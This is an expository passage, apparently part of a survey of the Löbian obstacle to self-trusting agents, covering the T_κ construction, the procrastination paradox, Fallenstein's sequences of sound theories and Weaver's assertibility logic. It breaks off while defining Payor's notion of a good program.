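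Now suppose that all theorems are true when κ is 5, and let κ be 6. Each axiom of trust then means that if T_κ proves φ, φ is true with 5 in place of κ, which is what we supposed. So every axiom is true when κ is 6, and therefore every theorem is too. The same argument works from any number to the next.

Löb's theorem does not apply, because T_κ never proves □_κ⌜φ⌝ → φ outright. For example, it proves that if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent. It cannot prove κ > 0, because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0.

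To use T_κ, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Let G be the goal "the world stays safe for κ steps", counted from the agent's action. Each agent acts for one step and then hands over to the next. Doing nothing counts as safe. Here is how a parent can approve a successor with the same theory and criterion.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, since anything is safe for 0 steps.
2. If κ is more than 0, the parent proves directly from its description of the world that building the successor is safe for the first step.
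3. The successor acts only after T_κ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps, counted from that action.
4. By the axiom of trust, the successor's action really does keep the world safe for κ−1 steps.
5. The first step and the κ−1 steps after it make κ steps.

The parent has now proved the same kind of statement that it requires of its successor. The successor can use the same five lines to approve a third agent, and so on without end. No agent has to move to a weaker theory. Each agent relies on its successor for one step fewer than it promises, but it never has to specify the number of steps.

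The designers can conclude more from a proof in T_κ than the agent can. A theorem of T_κ holds for every value of κ, so a proof that the world is safe for κ steps shows the designers that it is safe for any number of steps, and hence forever. The agent cannot in general infer that what holds for κ holds for every number. If it could, it would be able to use the theorem that T_κ is consistent when κ > 0 to prove that T_κ is consistent unconditionally. So T_κ provides indefinitely tiling trust but does not meet the requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief.

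It does only a little better on reflective and naturalistic trust. If an assistant reports that T_κ proves an action safe for κ steps, the machine can conclude only that the action is safe for κ−1 steps, and only if κ > 0. This is one step short of what the machine's criterion requires, so it may not act on the report.

The register world shows how much depends on the form of the goal. "The registers hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12" does not mention κ. If the successor proves that writing 2 and 6 achieves this, the parent may trust the proof only when κ > 0. For the action s of building the successor, it therefore gets no further than

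s → (κ = 0 ∨ ∅ ∨ G).

The designers know that the case κ = 0 is harmless, since they can set κ to any value. The agent cannot use this fact, and its criterion does not permit the construction.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in later agents can be as bad as too little. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same, and it is in exactly the same situation at the next step.

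In the procrastination paradox, an agent may put off pressing a button if it can prove that the button will get pressed later. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed after that. If it trusts its own proofs, the button gets pressed in both cases, so it may wait now. It repeats this argument at every step and never presses the button.

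The argument fits the suggester-verifier design with little change. The default action is to press the button, which has a utility of 1. The suggester proposes waiting and has to prove that waiting is at least as good. The utility of waiting is whatever the same agent will achieve from the next step on. If the agent's theory contained its own soundness schema, the suggester could supply this proof every time, and the verifier would accept it.

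Although we already know that such a theory is inconsistent, the argument that leads the agent to behave badly uses no trick sentence and nothing about how proofs work. It needs only enough trust in the agent's later reasoning. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post, rebuilds the paradox for agents that consult an oracle about one another's programs instead of searching for proofs. The post traces the flaw to a sequence of systems, one for each agent, in which each system considers the next one sound.

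An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot justify waiting, even if its program stays the same, so it takes its default action and presses the button. That is why Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The agent lacks the inference it would need to approve a harmless rewrite, and without that inference it also cannot put off its task forever. Anyone who adds the inference has to make sure that the agent still presses the button.

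A deadline removes the problem. If pressing the button counts only before midnight, the agent that acts just before midnight cannot leave it to a later agent, so it presses. Earlier agents can therefore safely leave the job to that agent. Without a deadline, each agent's reason for waiting depends on the next agent's reason, and none of these reasons is ever based on an agent actually pressing the button.

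Herreshoff's repaired sequence has no such end. Suppose the agent at step n reasons in Hₙ, and waits if it finds a proof that someone will press the button later. The agent trusts Hₙ₊₁, so it can prove that the next agent will either press the button or be right that someone else will. Every agent finds such a proof and waits, so nobody presses the button, even though H₀ proves that somebody will.

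Yudkowsky's write-up of a MIRI workshop in December 2013 gives a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series contains Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which all the axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic has extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, and so on. In such a model, somebody presses the button at a step whose number is one of the extra ones, although nobody presses it in the real sequence of steps. So no choice of condition could have kept Herreshoff's sequence from proving falsehoods as long as each theory proved the next one fully sound.

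An agent that reasons in T_κ avoids this problem because its trust eventually runs out. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press the button now or within the next κ steps. Pressing it now achieves the goal for every value of κ, but waiting fails if κ is 0, because any later press comes too late. T_κ proves only what is true for every value of κ, so it cannot prove that waiting achieves the goal, and the agent presses the button.

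### Trusting successors about safety

Since no endless series of sound theories can have full trust all the way along, the remaining option is to trust the next theory about fewer statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction that he and Paul Christiano worked out at the same workshop. The theory Fₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and a single extra axiom:

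n is clean → Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

This is Herreshoff's condition with a much weaker conclusion, except that "clean" now refers to proofs in ZFC. Each Fₙ proves that n is clean, and therefore that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument from the first bad number shows that all the theories are consistent, provided that ZFC is.

Unlike Herreshoff's theories, these are also sound. The extra axiom of Fₙ is only that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true, so everything that follows from it is true.

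Consistency is usually a poor substitute for soundness, but it is enough for Π₁ statements. A Π₁ statement says that every number t has some property, where a finite calculation can settle whether any particular t has it. "The water is below 40 feet at every hour" is an example in a world that a computer could simulate. If this statement is false, the water is too high at some hour, and Peano arithmetic can refute the statement by calculating what happens at that hour. So if F₆ proved a false Π₁ statement, it would also prove the statement's negation and would be inconsistent. F₅ proves that F₆ is consistent, and therefore that every Π₁ statement F₆ proves is true.

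Many parents need no more trust than this. The parent's argument used the soundness schema only for statements of the form b → (∅ ∨ G). In the register world, a finite calculation settles whether such a statement holds, so it is of the right kind. A parent that reasons in F₅ can therefore complete its argument about a successor that reasons in F₆, and the successor can do the same with F₇, all using the same criterion. For the dam, the method covers goals such as "the water never rises above the wall". Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which assumes that one could calculate whether the world survives until time t.

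The successors do lose theorems. For example, F₅ proves that F₆ is consistent, but F₆ does not. Fallenstein argues that these losses are limited, unlike those on the finite ladder. Logicians measure the strength of a theory with an ordinal, and since Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ proves, these ordinals never rise along the sequence. No sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so they eventually stop changing. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic, but had not had time to check.

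Fallenstein also notes that the condition can be stated without set theory, by calling a number clean if it does not encode a contradiction in F₀, the first theory of the sequence. The theories are then consistent if one accepts Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic with its own consistency added, that theory with *its* consistency added, and so on for every finite number of steps.

An agent at F₅ can rely on the conclusions of an assistant that reasons in F₆, or on its own later conclusions in F₆, when these are Π₁ statements. It can also generalise from individual cases if F₆ provably proves each one and they are all Π₁. The statement about hydras is not Π₁, because it says that for every hydra *there is* a step at which the player has cut off the last head, and no finite calculation could refute that claim about one hydra. Adding true Π₁ axioms to Peano arithmetic does not make the statement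 provable, so an agent in this sequence never starts its hydra-playing program.

The method also doesn't cover the statement "somebody presses the button sooner or later", for the same reason. No matter how long the button has gone unpressed, somebody might still press it. So a later agent's proof of the statement gives an earlier agent no reason to wait, and the paradox does not arise.

### Comparing actions over an endless future

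An action either meets a goal such as "never flood the valley" or fails to, and doing nothing may meet it. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the sequence to agents that compare how well their actions do. Their agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at each future step, and later steps count for less, with weights that add up to a finite total. Before taking an action, the agent must prove that the action's total weighted utility is at least that of the default.

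A finite calculation can refute a claim that compares two infinite sums, because of how the steps are weighted. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, so the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, with a total of 2. The proposed action has a utility of 0.5 at every step, the default has 0.9, and someone claims that the action is at least as good as the default.

After two steps, the action's total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The weights of all later steps add up to 0.5, so even with a perfect future its total could not exceed 1.25. The default's total is already 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, so the first two steps are enough to refute the claim.

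In general, the action is at least as good as the default exactly when no pair of cut-off times gives a refutation like this one. If we write m and k for the cut-offs, the claim becomes:

for all m and k, (the action's weighted utility up to m) + (all the weight after m) ≥ (the default's weighted utility up to k).

If the utilities, the weights and their total are all fractions that a program can calculate, this is a Π₁ statement. An agent that reasons in Fₙ can then show that whenever a later version proves such a comparison in Fₙ₊₁, the comparison is true. Fallenstein and Soares say this can be used to prove an analogue of their earlier result, in which an agent justifies rewriting itself into another of the same design, but they do not give the details.

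Weights also give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose it receives a utility of 1 at the step when it presses and 0 at every other step. With the weights above, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most ½. Waiting is therefore worse, so a sound theory cannot prove that it is at least as good as pressing. This depends on the agent caring less about later steps. If the designers want a result but don't care when it comes, the weights don't match what they want.

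### How far can trust go?

Logicians had studied sequences like Fallenstein's before anyone applied them to agents. Łełyk and Walsh recount that Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless series of theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, even if all the theories are sound. They also showed that Peano arithmetic can never prove, as a single general statement, that every theory in such a series proves the next consistent. Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's conditions are both consistent with this limit, since each theory has to check its own number.

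Each theory can prove something stronger than the consistency of the next, but only up to a limit. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number x such that...", where a finite calculation can check the condition for any given x. It is 2-consistent if it also proves no false statement of the form "there is a number x such that for every number y...", where a finite calculation can check the condition for any given x and y. According to Łełyk and Walsh, earlier work by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh shows that a program can list an endless series of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the 1-consistency of the next, at least if the theories need only extend a system of arithmetic weaker than Peano's. It also shows that no program can list such a series for 2-consistency.

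The positive result also covers the button, because a 1-consistent theory can prove "somebody presses the button at some step" only if it is true. Each theory in a series of this kind therefore trusts the next even about the button, but the paradox can't return. Suppose each agent searches for a limited time for a proof that somebody will press the button later, and presses it if the search fails. If nobody ever pressed it, every search would have succeeded, so the first agent would have found a proof of a false statement and its theory would not be 1-consistent. Some agent's search must therefore fail, and that agent presses the button. The result does not show when this happens, or whether agents with these theories could approve each other in practice.

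Łełyk and Walsh also consider series that no program can list, and find that some endless series with higher degrees of consistency exist among them. The answer then depends on how one describes the series in arithmetic. Such series are of little use to an agent, which has to work out what theory its successor will use.

### Giving up some arithmetic, or some introspection

All of these theories contain Peano arithmetic or something close to it, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on that. The logician Dan Willard has studied theories that are weak enough to prove their own consistency. Some of them lack the axiom that any two numbers have a product, so they can state that 2 × 6 = 12 but cannot prove that multiplication always gives a result. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem needs code numbers for longer and longer formulas, and these theories cannot prove that all of those numbers exist.

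Several of these theories prove their own consistency only for a restricted kind of proof, which may not use intermediate results as ordinary proofs do. Theories that don't assume that any two numbers have a sum, or even that every number has a next number, can prove it for ordinary proofs. Losing these assumptions would be a serious limitation for an agent. The agent would also have to get from the consistency of its theory to the truth of its successor's conclusions. In Fallenstein's sequence, that step relied on the fact that Peano arithmetic can prove that every false Π₁ statement has a refutation, and a theory this weak may be unable to prove it.

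*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that drop internal necessitation, which philosophers call positive introspection in this setting, but keep self-reference and the other conditions behind Löb's theorem. In both logics, whatever the agent knows is true, it believes whatever it knows, and it never believes a contradiction.

The two logics differ in a single axiom about belief. In the first, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second is weaker and requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Under either axiom, an agent can believe φ while unsure whether it knows φ.

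The paper shows that Löb's theorem does not follow in either logic. This gives only limited protection, because another self-referential sentence causes problems even without introspection. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". The paper assumes that its agents can form such sentences.

1. Suppose the agent knows K. What it knows is true, so K is true, and the agent does not know K. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know K.
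2. This is what K states, so the logic has proved K.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So it knows K, which contradicts line 1.

Logicians call this the paradox of the knower. It uses only necessitation and the axiom that knowledge is true. Both logics contain these, so both become inconsistent once such a sentence is available. The argument does not apply to the agent's beliefs, which may be false, so one could keep the part of each logic that deals only with belief.

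Even a consistent logic of this kind would not yet let a parent approve its successor. The paper does not discuss successors, but the parent's argument from the register world shows why. The parent learns from the successor's program that the successor acts only on proofs. To use the axiom that knowledge is true, the parent would also have to assume that the successor knows whatever it proves. That assumption and the axiom together imply that whatever the successor proves is true, which is the soundness schema again. Löb's theorem still applies to this schema, because provability satisfies all the theorem's conditions regardless of the logic's axioms for knowledge. The parent can avoid the schema by relying on belief instead, but then it has no axiom for inferring the numbers in the registers from the successor's beliefs.

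## Can one rule work if the agent may act on weaker conclusions?

A parent that uses the criterion b → (∅ ∨ G) can show that its successor's actions are *provably* acceptable, but Löb's theorem blocks the step from there to showing that they are acceptable. The parent would no longer need that step if the designer kept the theory T but let the agent act on a proof that an action is provably acceptable. The difficulty is loosening the criterion without allowing bad actions.

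### A licence that approves everything

Write φ for the statement b → (∅ ∨ G) about some particular action b. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider replacing φ with a statement χ, supplied by the diagonal lemma, for which T proves

χ ↔ (φ ∨ □⌜χ⌝).

In words, b is acceptable if it leads to nothing or to the goal, or if T proves that b is acceptable in this same sense. The agent may do b once it has proved χ. This rule is attractive because the parent can trust its successor's proofs of χ. If the parent learns from the successor's program that T proves χ for some action, then □⌜χ⌝ is true, and χ follows by definition.

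It might seem that φ still has to come in somewhere. An action is acceptable if φ holds, or if T proves that φ holds or that T proves it, and so on, so one expects to reach φ at some depth. In fact the agent never needs φ:

1. □⌜χ⌝ → χ. This is the second alternative in the definition.
2. χ. By Löb's theorem, from line 1.

The argument works for any action, so the agent may write 5 in both registers. Like Henkin's sentence, χ is provable because it follows from its own provability. The split criterion ψ avoids this problem because, for an outside action, it ends in a plain statement about the goal.

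Merging the two halves of ψ into one criterion, so that nobody has to sort actions into kinds, also fails. The merged criterion permits an action if either the goal comes about or every action the agent takes afterwards provably satisfies the same criterion. Let E be the statement that all actions satisfy the merged criterion. If T proves E, then T proves that each later action satisfies the criterion, so the second alternative holds for every action and E is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves E, and the agent may do anything.

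### Counting the layers

The next proposal avoids self-reference. The agent may act if φ holds, or if T proves φ, or if T proves that T proves φ, to any depth. Write □ᵏ⌜φ⌝ for the statement with k layers of provability, so that □²⌜φ⌝ is □⌜□⌜φ⌝⌝ and □⁰⌜φ⌝ is φ itself. The licence is then

for some number k, □ᵏ⌜φ⌝.

This licence does not permit everything. If T is sound and proves the licence for φ, then □ᵏ⌜φ⌝ is true for some k. Soundness lets us remove the boxes one at a time, so φ is true. A sound T therefore never proves the licence for writing two fives.

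The parent, however, still cannot approve a copy of itself. The successor acts only after proving that some k exists, so the parent knows only

□⌜for some number k, □ᵏ⌜φ⌝⌝.

If the parent knew that k was 4, it would have a statement with five layers, which would satisfy the licence. But the claim that k exists is inside another □, and the parent could remove that □ only by trusting the successor's proof. T cannot prove that this step is valid for a bad action. If it could, Löb's theorem would give a proof of the licence for that action.

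Weaver developed a more elaborate proposal from a similar rule. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), he wrote his paper in response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's and gave a tutorial on it on the first day of MIRI's workshop that December. Fallenstein replied to the simpler rule the same day in a forum post, *Naturalistic trust among AIs*.

In the post, an agent reads the display of a theorem prover that it knows uses the same theory as it does, much as Weaver's machine receives reports from its assistant. If the display shows a lemma that would make some action safe, the agent can prove that the action is provably safe. Under Weaver's simpler rule, it may then take that action.

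Suppose the prover displays a statement whenever it has a proof of the statement, a proof that the statement is provable, or a proof with any larger number of such layers. The agent then learns that some number of layers is enough, but not which number, so it cannot use the lemma. It could act if the display also showed the number.

Fallenstein argues that this refusal is partly right. In the post's parable, a mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor has established it, and she has checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor accepted it from her own advisor for the same reason, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has a reason to believe the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it.

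A number on the display rules this out. If a prover relies on another prover's display that reads 1,584, its own display must read at least 1,585. The numbers therefore fall at every step back along the chain, and since whole numbers cannot fall forever, some prover must have proved the theorem directly. All the provers can use the same theory, whereas on the finite ladder of theories the theory gets weaker at each step.

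Fallenstein argues that infinite chains of advisors matter even if the real world has none, because ordinary mathematics can describe them, and so a method that goes wrong in them can lead to an actual contradiction. For instance, if each advisor reasons in a theory that contains its own soundness schema, one can turn the parable into a proof that the theory is inconsistent.

A reader of the post described a more ordinary case, in which a program writes "a proof of X exists" to its disk, shuts down and finds the record when it restarts. On Saturday it relies on Friday's record, which relied on Thursday's. The dam agent could have the same problem if it kept its conclusions for centuries but threw away the proofs. Storing the number of layers with each conclusion would show that the chain has a beginning, but it would not recover the proof.

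### When knowing enough is not enough

Weaver describes four situations in which an agent seems entitled to act but cannot. Three are already familiar: the assistant's report, the proof that is too long to write down, and the general statement for which the agent knows only that every case is provable. The fourth, which Weaver calls disjunctive trust, arises when the agent has proved

A ∨ □⌜A⌝,

where A is a statement that would permit an action. If A is true, the agent may act. If A is provable, it is presumably true, so the agent should again be able to act. But the agent may not know which alternative holds.

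In Muehlhauser's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), an interview for MIRI, Weaver imagines having proved both that a spaceship will not blow up if the Riemann Hypothesis is true and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The ship seems to be safe either way. But he has proved neither that it is safe nor that its safety is provable, so he cannot build it.

The simplest repair is to let □⌜A⌝ permit whatever A permits. This covers the assistant's report and the very long proof, but not the spaceship or the general statement. It fails for the general statement because proving that each case is provable does not prove that the general statement is provable. Weaver's argument about consistency showed that no consistent theory of the usual kind can always get from the first to the second.

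Weaver also rejects adding a truth predicate so that the agent can reason that A is true in either case. A truth predicate that applies to statements about itself leads to contradiction. One restricted to the original theory does not cover proofs that use the new predicate, so the agent could again prove that a proof of A exists without being able to infer A.

The other repair is to let a statement permit an action if the statement would permit it with every provability predicate □ deleted. But these deletions can make a true statement false. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it also proves 0 = 1. After the deletions, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

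### Assertibility

Weaver's own repair uses the idea of a statement that someone would be fully justified in asserting. Such a statement has a warrant, which in mathematics is a conclusive argument but not necessarily a formal proof from a fixed set of axioms. Write Ass(A) for "A is assertible". This notion might seem too vague for mathematics, or even meaningless. Weaver's main answer is to give axioms for it and show that they work:

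- Ass(A ∨ B) holds exactly when Ass(A) or Ass(B) holds.
- Ass(A ∧ B) holds exactly when Ass(A) and Ass(B) both hold.
- If Ass(A(n)) holds for some number n, then "for some n, A(n)" is assertible.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when Ass(A(n)) holds for every n.
- If Ass(A → B) and Ass(A) hold, then Ass(B) holds.
- Capture: A → Ass(A), for every statement A.

Provability does not satisfy all of these. T may prove "A or B" without proving either one, and it may prove every case of a general statement without proving the statement. Capture also fails, because a consistent T does not prove the true statement that T is consistent.

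Weaver justifies capture by requiring a warrant to be recognisable as one, so anyone who has a conclusive argument for A can convert it into an argument that A is assertible. He omits the reverse principle, release (Ass(A) → A). Accepting release would mean declaring all conclusive arguments correct at once, including those that use release, which he regards as circular.

The logic is intuitionistic, which means it does not assume "B or not B" for every statement B. Weaver drops this assumption for statements about assertibility but keeps it for ordinary arithmetic, so the agent can still do all its usual mathematics. If two arguments each depend on the other for their validity, there may be no fact about whether either is valid.

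Even sentences that refer to themselves do no harm. Let U be the sentence "U is not assertible".

1. Suppose U. Then U is not assertible, since that is what U states. But by capture, U is assertible. This is a contradiction, so U is false.
2. By capture again, "U is false" is assertible.
3. If U were assertible too, then 0 = 1 would be assertible, by the axiom for A → B.

The argument stops here because release is not available. If it were, Ass(U) would imply U. Line 1 refuted U, so U would not be assertible. But U states exactly that, so U would be both true and false. Assuming that U is either assertible or not is also a problem, because it leads to a proof that 0 = 1 is assertible.

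The axioms have an odd consequence that Weaver does not discuss. Since he keeps "A or not A" for arithmetic, capture implies that for any arithmetical statement, either the statement or its negation is assertible. For example, either the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation is assertible, even if nobody could ever find a conclusive argument for either. So in arithmetic, assertibility behaves more like truth than like having a justification.

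The agent also cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. Suppose it is not. By line 3, U is not assertible, which is what U states, but line 1 showed that U is false. So the axioms refute the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible. They do not prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, because that step requires the part of classical logic that Weaver leaves out.

### What the agent can prove about its own theory

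Let T be a theory about whole numbers that extends Peano arithmetic. Let T_Ass be T with the predicate Ass and the axioms above added, and induction extended to statements that contain Ass. T_Ass also has an axiom, which Weaver calls the jump axiom, stating that all of these axioms are assertible. Capture already implies that any particular axiom is assertible, but T_Ass has infinitely many axioms, and the jump axiom covers them in one statement. From here on, □ means "provable in T_Ass".

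Weaver's Theorem 3.1 is that T_Ass proves

- for every statement A, □⌜A⌝ → Ass(A), and
- Ass("T_Ass is consistent").

The first part can be proved in T_Ass by induction on the lines of an arbitrary proof. If a line is an axiom, it is assertible by the jump axiom, or by capture if it is the jump axiom itself. Every other line B follows from two earlier lines, A and A → B, and is assertible if both of them are. So every line is assertible, including the last.

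The second part uses Weaver's earlier argument that a theory can prove, for each number g, that it proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The first part implies that each of these statements is assertible. The axiom for general statements then implies that "no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1" is assertible.

Löb's theorem does not block this, because the agent can infer only Ass(A) from □⌜A⌝, and without release it cannot go from Ass(A) to A. T_Ass proves no statement about numbers that T does not, because any structure that satisfies the axioms of T also satisfies those of T_Ass if we treat every sentence as assertible.

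That way of satisfying the axioms is worrying because an agent that may act on assertible statements would be dangerous if every statement were assertible. Theorem 3.2 addresses this by showing that if T is sound and A is a false statement of arithmetic, then T_Ass proves neither A nor Assᵏ(A) for any k. Here Assᵏ(A) is A with Ass applied k times, so Ass²(A) is Ass(Ass(A)).

The proof builds a growing list of rejected statements in stages. At stage 0, the list contains every false statement of arithmetic, but no statement of the form Ass(A). At each later stage, the proof adds Ass(A) if A was on the list at the previous stage. So 0 = 1 is on the list from stage 0, Ass(0 = 1) from stage 1, and Ass²(0 = 1) from stage 2. The proof adds a conditional A → B at a given stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, B is on the list and A is not.

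Release fails this test because, at stage 0, 0 = 1 is on the list and Ass(0 = 1) is not, so Ass(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 joins the list. Capture never joins, because A is always on the list before Ass(A). Weaver checks that no axiom of T_Ass ever joins, and that statements off the list never imply one that is on it, so no theorem of T_Ass is ever on the list. If A is false, Assᵏ(A) joins at stage k, so T_Ass does not prove it.

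This requires T to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. T_Ass contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that T_Ass proves 0 = 1. By Theorem 3.1, T_Ass then proves Ass(0 = 1). Everything follows from 0 = 1, so T_Ass also proves that every other statement is assertible.

### Acting on assertible statements

Weaver proposes one new rule, under which Ass(A) permits any action that A permits. The agent need not treat Ass(A) as a reason to believe A. The rule deals with the four cases as follows.

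| What the agent has proved | What it can infer |
|---|---|
| □⌜A⌝, from an assistant's report | Ass(A), by Theorem 3.1 |
| □⌜A⌝, where the proof is too long to write down | Ass(A), by Theorem 3.1 |
| for every n, □⌜A(n)⌝ | Ass(A(n)) for every n, and so Ass("for every n, A(n)") |
| A ∨ □⌜A⌝ | Ass(A) in both cases: by capture if A holds, by Theorem 3.1 if □⌜A⌝ does |

Weaver may build his spaceship, and the agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic may start its hydra-playing program. That agent still cannot prove that the player always wins, but it knows that it has a proof for hydras of each height. This makes the general statement assertible, which is enough for the agent to act.

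The rule avoids the fault of simply deleting every □. From a proof of □⌜A⌝ → □⌜B⌝, the agent cannot infer Ass(A → B), because the axioms do not let it move an implication inside Ass. So the agent cannot use the theorem about Peano arithmetic's consistency to justify anything that "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" would justify.

Theorem 3.2 gives the designers their guarantee. If A is a statement of arithmetic and T is sound, then A is true whenever the agent proves Assᵏ(A), however many layers there are. Weaver expects similar results for stronger theories. He suggests that one could prove a version of the theorem for ZFC by assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist.

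Fallenstein's theorem prover still causes a problem. Suppose an assistant also reasons in T_Ass and reports A once it has proved Assᵏ(A) for some k, without giving k. The agent can conclude that Assᵏ(A) is true for some k, but Weaver's rule applies only to a specific k.

The list of rejected statements shows that T_Ass cannot prove, in general, that "for some k of at least 1, Assᵏ(A)" implies Assⁿ(A) for a specific n. When A is 0 = 1, Ass⁵(A) joins the list at stage 5, and the same happens for any other definite number. But "for some k of at least 1, Assᵏ(A)" never joins, because at every stage Assᵏ(A) has not yet joined for larger values of k. The designers should therefore make assistants report the number of layers.

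### Letting a successor act

Weaver considers it much harder to let another agent act than to accept a single report from it, because a parent that builds a successor has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. One option is to let the successor think but not act, so that its conclusions are only reports. If the successor has to act, Weaver gives the two agents slightly different rules for when they may act.

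In the interview with Muehlhauser, he explains that if Ass(A) is good enough to act on, so is Ass²(A), and so on up to Ass⁹(A). An agent that accepts nine layers should be willing to build a successor that accepts only eight. For a goal G, the parent may take an action b after proving b → Ass⁹(G), while its successor has to prove b → Ass⁸(G). Let s be the action of building the successor. The parent assumes that it does s and reasons as follows.

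1. The successor takes an action b only if T_Ass proves b → Ass⁸(G). The parent learns this from the successor's program.
2. The successor takes some action b.
3. By Theorem 3.1, b → Ass⁸(G) is assertible.
4. Since the successor takes action b, "the successor does b" is assertible by capture. With line 3, this means that Ass⁸(G) is assertible.
5. That is, Ass⁹(G).

So the parent has proved s → Ass⁹(G) and may build the successor. It only had to predict that the successor will do something, not what it will do. Weaver suggests two ways to ensure that line 2 holds. The parent might know a slow method that is certain to work and build the successor to look for a faster one. Or the designers could define G so that a complete but unsuccessful search counts as an acceptable result.

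The successor can build a third agent that accepts seven layers, and so on. An agent with no layers left has to prove b → G. It cannot approve a further successor in this way, so the dam agent could justify nine moves to new computers but not a tenth. Like the finite ladder of theories, this arrangement allows only a limited number of successors, but here all the agents reason in T_Ass.

The agents keep the same theory and can prove the same things, but they lose permission to take some actions as their layers run out. If T is Peano arithmetic, an agent that accepts at least one layer may start the hydra-playing program, because it is assertible that the program always finishes. An agent with no layers left would have to prove this outright, which is impossible in T_Ass. On the other hand, a finite chain cannot put off pressing a button forever, because the agent with no layers left must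 either press it or do nothing.

For an endless chain, Weaver adds infinitely many new constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

The first agent accepts κ₁ layers of assertibility, the second κ₂, and so on. The argument is the same as before, with κ₁ in place of nine and κ₂ in place of eight, but now every agent can approve another.

No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of these equations, since a sequence of whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But the equations do not contradict each other, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers such as κ₁ = 100, κ₂ = 99 and κ₃ = 98 can satisfy those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. Fallenstein's construction has only one constant κ, which can be an ordinary number.

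### What the endless chain costs

Each successive licence looks stricter, because κ₂ is one less than κ₁. Weaver regards the licences as equivalent in effect because none of the constants has a definite value. Adding one to each κ turns the second agent's licence into the first agent's without changing what either can prove. Still, the agents do not have literally the same criterion of action.

The licences also break Weaver's own rule. Suppose an assistant reports that T_Ass proves b → Ass^κ₁(G). The delegating agent can infer that this implication is assertible, which gives b → Ass^(κ₁+1)(G). That is one layer more than its licence allows, so it is still not permitted to do b on the basis of the report. Weaver suggests that infinite degrees of assertibility might fix this, but does not work out the details.

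The constants cause a more serious problem. Weaver assumes, without proving it, that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 still hold after he adds them. The version of Theorem 3.2 does not, if one builds the enlarged theory in the same way as T_Ass, with the jump axiom covering the new equations:

1. For every number k, the theory proves κ₁ ≥ k. With k of the equations it can prove that κ₁ = κₖ₊₁ + k, which is at least k.
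2. The theory can prove this about all k at once. By Theorem 3.1, it follows that κ₁ ≥ k is assertible for every k.
3. By the axiom for general statements, "κ₁ is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. But the theory refutes this statement, since κ₁ is smaller than κ₁ + 1. By capture, the refutation is assertible too, so 0 = 1 is assertible.
5. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so G is assertible. Capture adds further layers, which gives Ass^κ₁(G).

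The agent can therefore prove b → Ass^κ₁(G) for any action b, including writing 5 in both registers. The original proof of Theorem 3.2 required the axioms of T to be true of ordinary numbers, but the new equations are not true of them. The theory remains consistent, but consistency is not enough for an agent that may act on assertible statements.

Leaving the equations out of the jump axiom would block this argument at line 2. But then Theorem 3.1 would no longer cover proofs that use the equations. The successor might use the equations, so the parent could not complete its own argument. Finite chains avoid the problem because they do not need the constants.

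Weaver did not claim to have found a natural solution. He thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions had "a nonstandard flavor" and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. In the interview, he says this idea is made precise by a theorem Yudkowsky had already written up, about endless series of theories that prove each other sound. He also connects the idea with procrastination. It isn't clear that an agent should be allowed to hand its goal to a duplicate, because the duplicate might do the same, and so on forever.

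This doubt does not apply to goals such as "do not destroy the world", for which Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories permits an endless chain without nonstandard numbers. For general goals, Weaver said the description of the problem lacked something essential. Of the approaches available in 2014, he preferred Fallenstein's construction with κ to his own.

### Relying on proofs that will exist later

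In the forum post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor returns to the idea of letting an agent act on a weaker conclusion. He uses the toy world in which a program may be offered chocolate or a successor. The program and every successor in the chain should accept the chocolate. Payor first considers a program that accepts a successor only after proving that all later programs in its chain will take the chocolate. Because of Löb's theorem, this program does not accept itself as a successor.

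Payor therefore defines a weaker notion of a good program. A program X is good if

- X accepts the chocolate, and
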